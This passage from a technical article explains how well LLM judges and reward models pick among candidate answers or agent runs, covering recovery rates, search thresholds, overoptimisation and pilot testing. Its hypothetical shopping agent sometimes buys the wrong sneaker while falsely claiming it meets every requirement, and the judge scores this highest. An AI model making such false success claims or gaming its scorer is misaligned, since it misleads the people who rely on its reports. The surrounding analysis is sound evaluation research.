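| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five did worse within prompts than overall. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain in this setting requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and recovering three-quarters requires 0.76. Rescaling the scores to better match the reference scores can't help if it leaves their order unchanged.

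In one test on 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's recovery rose from 21 percent when it scored the answers separately to 61 percent when it compared them directly. Most of the gain came from pairs whose separate scores had tied. Among those tied pairs whose reference scores differed, the comparison picked the better answer 78.5 percent of the time. Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because the test included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.

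With four answers per prompt, however, comparing all six pairs led to lower recovery than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 and from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. These tests had only 40 and 100 prompts. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also almost four times as high as in the main study, which suggests that recovery depends heavily on the test set.

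All the evidence above comes from chat answers, whose reference scores only approximate quality. Agent runs that either pass or fail may vary more within a task. On 512 mathematics problems with right or wrong answers, Landesberg found a smaller gap between the overall correlation (0.38) and the within-problem correlation (0.30), but recovery was still only about 30 percent. For software agents, Iyengar found that the R2E-Gym scorer had an AUROC of 0.79 when it compared runs from all tasks and only slightly less, 0.75, when it compared runs of the same task. The gains that Kwok and colleagues reported for LLM-as-a-Verifier correspond to a recovery of 38 percent on Terminal-Bench V2 and 25 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

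The candidates in a test also affect how good the judge looks. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 percent. The judge was no better at choosing between similar answers, which is what best-of-N usually requires.

### Why search needs a more accurate judge

Best-of-N requires one good choice per task, while a search requires one at every step. If the judge keeps the right branch 90 percent of the time at each step, a search that can't go back stays on the right path through 5 steps in 59 percent of cases and through 15 steps in 21 percent. Carrying several branches forward, or returning to earlier ones, makes the search less likely to lose the right path.

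The same arithmetic is also the main argument for search. If a policy makes the right choice 80 percent of the time at each of 15 steps, only 3.5 percent of its complete runs will have no mistakes. Best-of-N would need dozens of runs to find a good one, whereas a search can correct mistakes at each step.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (February 2024), Chen, White and colleagues found that a judge must be about 90 percent accurate for tree search to be worthwhile. The policy was CodeLlama-13B, which wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. They controlled the judge's accuracy by taking scores based on the correct answers and randomly inverting a set share of them. On the database tasks, the judge had to be about 80 percent accurate before any method beat the greedy output. Tree search did worse than choosing among five finished programs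 until accuracy reached about 90 percent.

They then measured how often real judges gave the correct program a higher score than a wrong one. Spider and Bird are the sets of database tasks, and GSM8K is the set of mathematics problems:

| Untrained judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
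| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

On the database tasks, showing GPT-3.5 the results of running each program helped more than switching to GPT-4. In the last row, a program that failed to run also automatically scored 0. Even with this help, tree search did no better than choosing among finished programs, solving 66.0 percent of the Spider tasks compared with 67.0 percent, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

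The study also shows how a search can lose a correct answer it has already found. In one method, the policy repeatedly revised its program until the judge accepted it. This method failed on 37 Spider tasks where choosing among finished programs succeeded. In 15 of them, the policy had written a correct program, but the judge then rated a wrong revision higher.

The 90 percent threshold comes from short programs written by a model that was already modest in 2024, and real judges don't make their mistakes at random, so it is not a general rule. Koh and colleagues' web agent gained more from tree search than from choosing among finished runs, probably because the judge could see the result of each action. The study by Chen and colleagues supports the weaker conclusion that a judge good enough for best-of-N may not be good enough for search. The fine-tuned JETTS judges' poor results in beam search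 also fit this conclusion.

### How more candidates can lower success

A judge with fixed error rates produces a plateau, but a judge with rare, severe errors can make success fall. Suppose 30 percent of an agent's runs buy the right sneaker and 69 percent buy an obviously wrong one. The remaining 1 percent buy a wrong one but include a convincing false claim that it meets every requirement. The judge ranks the right runs above the obviously wrong ones, but it gives the false claims the highest score of all. The agent then succeeds when its N runs include at least one good run and no false claim, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

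| Runs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 79% | 88% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

The judge is wrong about only one run in 100, and the first ten runs nearly triple the success rate. After that, more runs mainly give the agent more chances to produce the one kind of failure that the judge wrongly scores as a success.

Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured it carefully for language models. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected the best of n answers with a small model and scored the winners with the large one. For best-of-n, the true score followed

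R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where α and β depend on the small model. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it with up to 60,000 answers. Larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores.

An agent that picks the best of a few runs selects much less aggressively than one that picks from thousands. With five runs, d is 0.9, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Overoptimisation is therefore less of a danger for best-of-5 than for a search that scores hundreds of states, unless the policy often produces bad runs that the judge scores highly.

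Random noise in the scores isn't enough to make quality fall with more search. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. The noise reduces the benefit of choosing high-scoring answers but doesn't make that choice harmful. For quality to fall, the scores must contain another kind of error, such as rare extreme mistakes or a systematic preference for some type of bad answer.

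### The maximum of noisy scores

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, nevertheless derive a limit on useful search from random noise alone. They assume that one of n candidates is correct and that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. Every score includes independent noise with standard deviation σ. The best of the n − 1 wrong scores is then likely to be a lucky one, and on average it exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about

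σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Setting this equal to Δ gives their maximum useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates when the quality gap equals the noise, about 8 when the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 when it is three times the noise. A somewhat better scorer can therefore support a much wider search.

They tested this with beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. A beam of width k kept k unfinished solutions and tried k continuations of each, so k = 4 meant 16 candidates per step. One scorer was the policy's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text. The other was a trained process reward model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

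| Policy | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Trained scorer, k = 1 | Trained scorer, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The scorer clearly determined whether search helped. The two drops with perplexity are less certain, because the standard errors at k = 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. Neither scorer was a prompted judge, so the experiment doesn't show where an untrained judge would fall between them.

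The formula doesn't explain the falls in accuracy very well. It gives the point at which the highest score among the wrong candidates overtakes the correct candidate's score on average, but selection can still be useful beyond it. With 16 candidates and a quality gap equal to the noise, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 26 percent of the time, while random selection would pick it 6 percent of the time. Drawing more candidates from a real policy also usually adds some correct ones. If accuracy really did fall, a likelier cause is that perplexity favours certain wrong answers, for example because they use common phrases.

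### When best-of-N stops being the best method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that does allow for rare, severe errors. They compare best-of-N with an ideal policy and show that its shortfall is at most on the order of

C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

for rewards between 0 and 1. C measures how rarely the policy produces the answers that the ideal policy would give, and ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the policy's own answers. The first term falls as N grows, because good answers become more likely to appear. The second term rises because answers that the scorer badly overrates also become more likely to appear. The best N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate scorer can make use of more candidates.

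With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is close to the best possible method if the policy gives a reasonable probability to every answer the ideal policy would give. If some of those answers are extremely improbable, the scorer's errors become a problem before best-of-N has drawn enough samples to find them. In the worst case, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.05 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

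Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious alternative called inference-time pessimism. It uses the sampled scores to set a cutoff, then accepts answers above the cutoff at random, with a probability that grows with the score. One rare answer with a very high score is therefore not chosen every time. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-N improved at first and then got worse as N grew, while inference-time pessimism did not get worse. The method needs numerical scores, so it could in principle use a prompted judge's expected scores.

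For trained reward models, the amount of training data also limits how much selection can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the strength of selection. For best-of-N, K is about ln N, so the useful number of candidates grows with the amount of data. An untrained judge has no M, so users can't apply this law to work out how many runs the judge can usefully choose from.

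### When theory guarantees that search helps

Search can save computation even when the judge of unfinished runs is imperfect. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse a search that carries many unfinished solutions forward, drops those with low scores and copies those with high ones. Their condition for saving computation is that each state's score is close to the average score of the states the policy reaches next. If a product page scores 0.6 but the states that follow it average 0.4, the two differ by a factor of 1.5.

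Let 1 + ε be the largest such factor anywhere in the task. Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case, any method using these scores needs computation that grows at least as fast as

(1 + ε)^(2T/3)

for a task of T steps. With ε = 0.5, this factor is about 58 for 15 steps and about 11 million for 60 steps. If ε is no larger than about 1/T, the factor stays below 2, and the search they analyse needs computation that grows only with a power of T. For a 15-step task, this means that the scores must agree to within about 7 percent at every step.

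The score of a finished solution must also equal its true reward, so a judge can't meet the condition by giving every state the same score. The scores of neighbouring states must be within a fixed factor of each other. Several web agents score states as 0, 0.5 or 1, which breaks this limit whenever a state scores 0. The theory therefore doesn't cover those agents. Their searches can still work, because a worst-case guarantee needs stricter conditions than most tasks do.

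Scores based on a model's own probabilities need a different condition. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that beam search can find the best answer efficiently if, at every step, the model assigns a clearly higher probability to the path leading to that answer than to any other path. They also construct a case where this condition fails and a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. This can happen when the correct first step is unusual.

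### What to measure before trusting a judge

None of these thresholds carries over directly to a new agent, so a user has to test the judge on that agent's own runs. This takes a pilot in which the agent makes several runs at each task and a person or a program labels every run as a success or failure:

| Measurement | How to get it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy run, mean-of-N and oracle | Make one greedy run per task and use the labels of the sampled runs | How much a judge could gain |
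| Accuracy on mixed pairs | Pair a success with a failure at the same task, counting ties as half right | Whether the judge can tell the agent's good runs from its bad ones |
| Recovery | Have the judge choose among the planned number of runs | How much of the possible gain it delivers |
| Shares of good and bad runs accepted | Have the judge accept or reject each run | Where success will level off |
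| Success with fewer runs | Repeat the selection on smaller subsets of the labelled runs | Whether the last few runs are worth their cost |

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. With 50 independent mixed pairs and a judge that is right 70 percent of the time, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful judge from random guessing, but not to choose between two good judges. Pairs from the same task provide less information than the same number of pairs from different tasks.

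Iyengar shows that such a pilot can be enough for planning. The method estimates error rates from half of the tasks and uses them to decide how to spend the budget on the other half. In each setting, the best version of the method came within about 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always asking nine judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For software agents, the plan had to account for the scorer being more lenient on easy issues. Assuming the same error rates for all issues lost 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 when the rates could vary.

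For beam search, Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths of 1 and 2 on a small set of tasks before trying anything wider. They also suggest checking the gap between the two highest scores, which was under 0.1 in 44 percent of the perplexity-based choices they examined in one subject. Landesberg's results suggest that this gap is a poor guide to which individual choices need a second opinion, because it had almost no correlation with how much a better judge would have improved the choice. The spread of five repeated scores was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.26.

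The measurements have to be repeated when the agent changes, because a threshold that worked for one agent may accept too many of a stronger agent's failures. Iyengar compared wrong programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and found that those from better models passed the standard tests more often. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. In another comparison, most of the 19 trained reward models also gave higher scores to a stronger model's wrong answers, but resetting the acceptance threshold for each model removed the difference.
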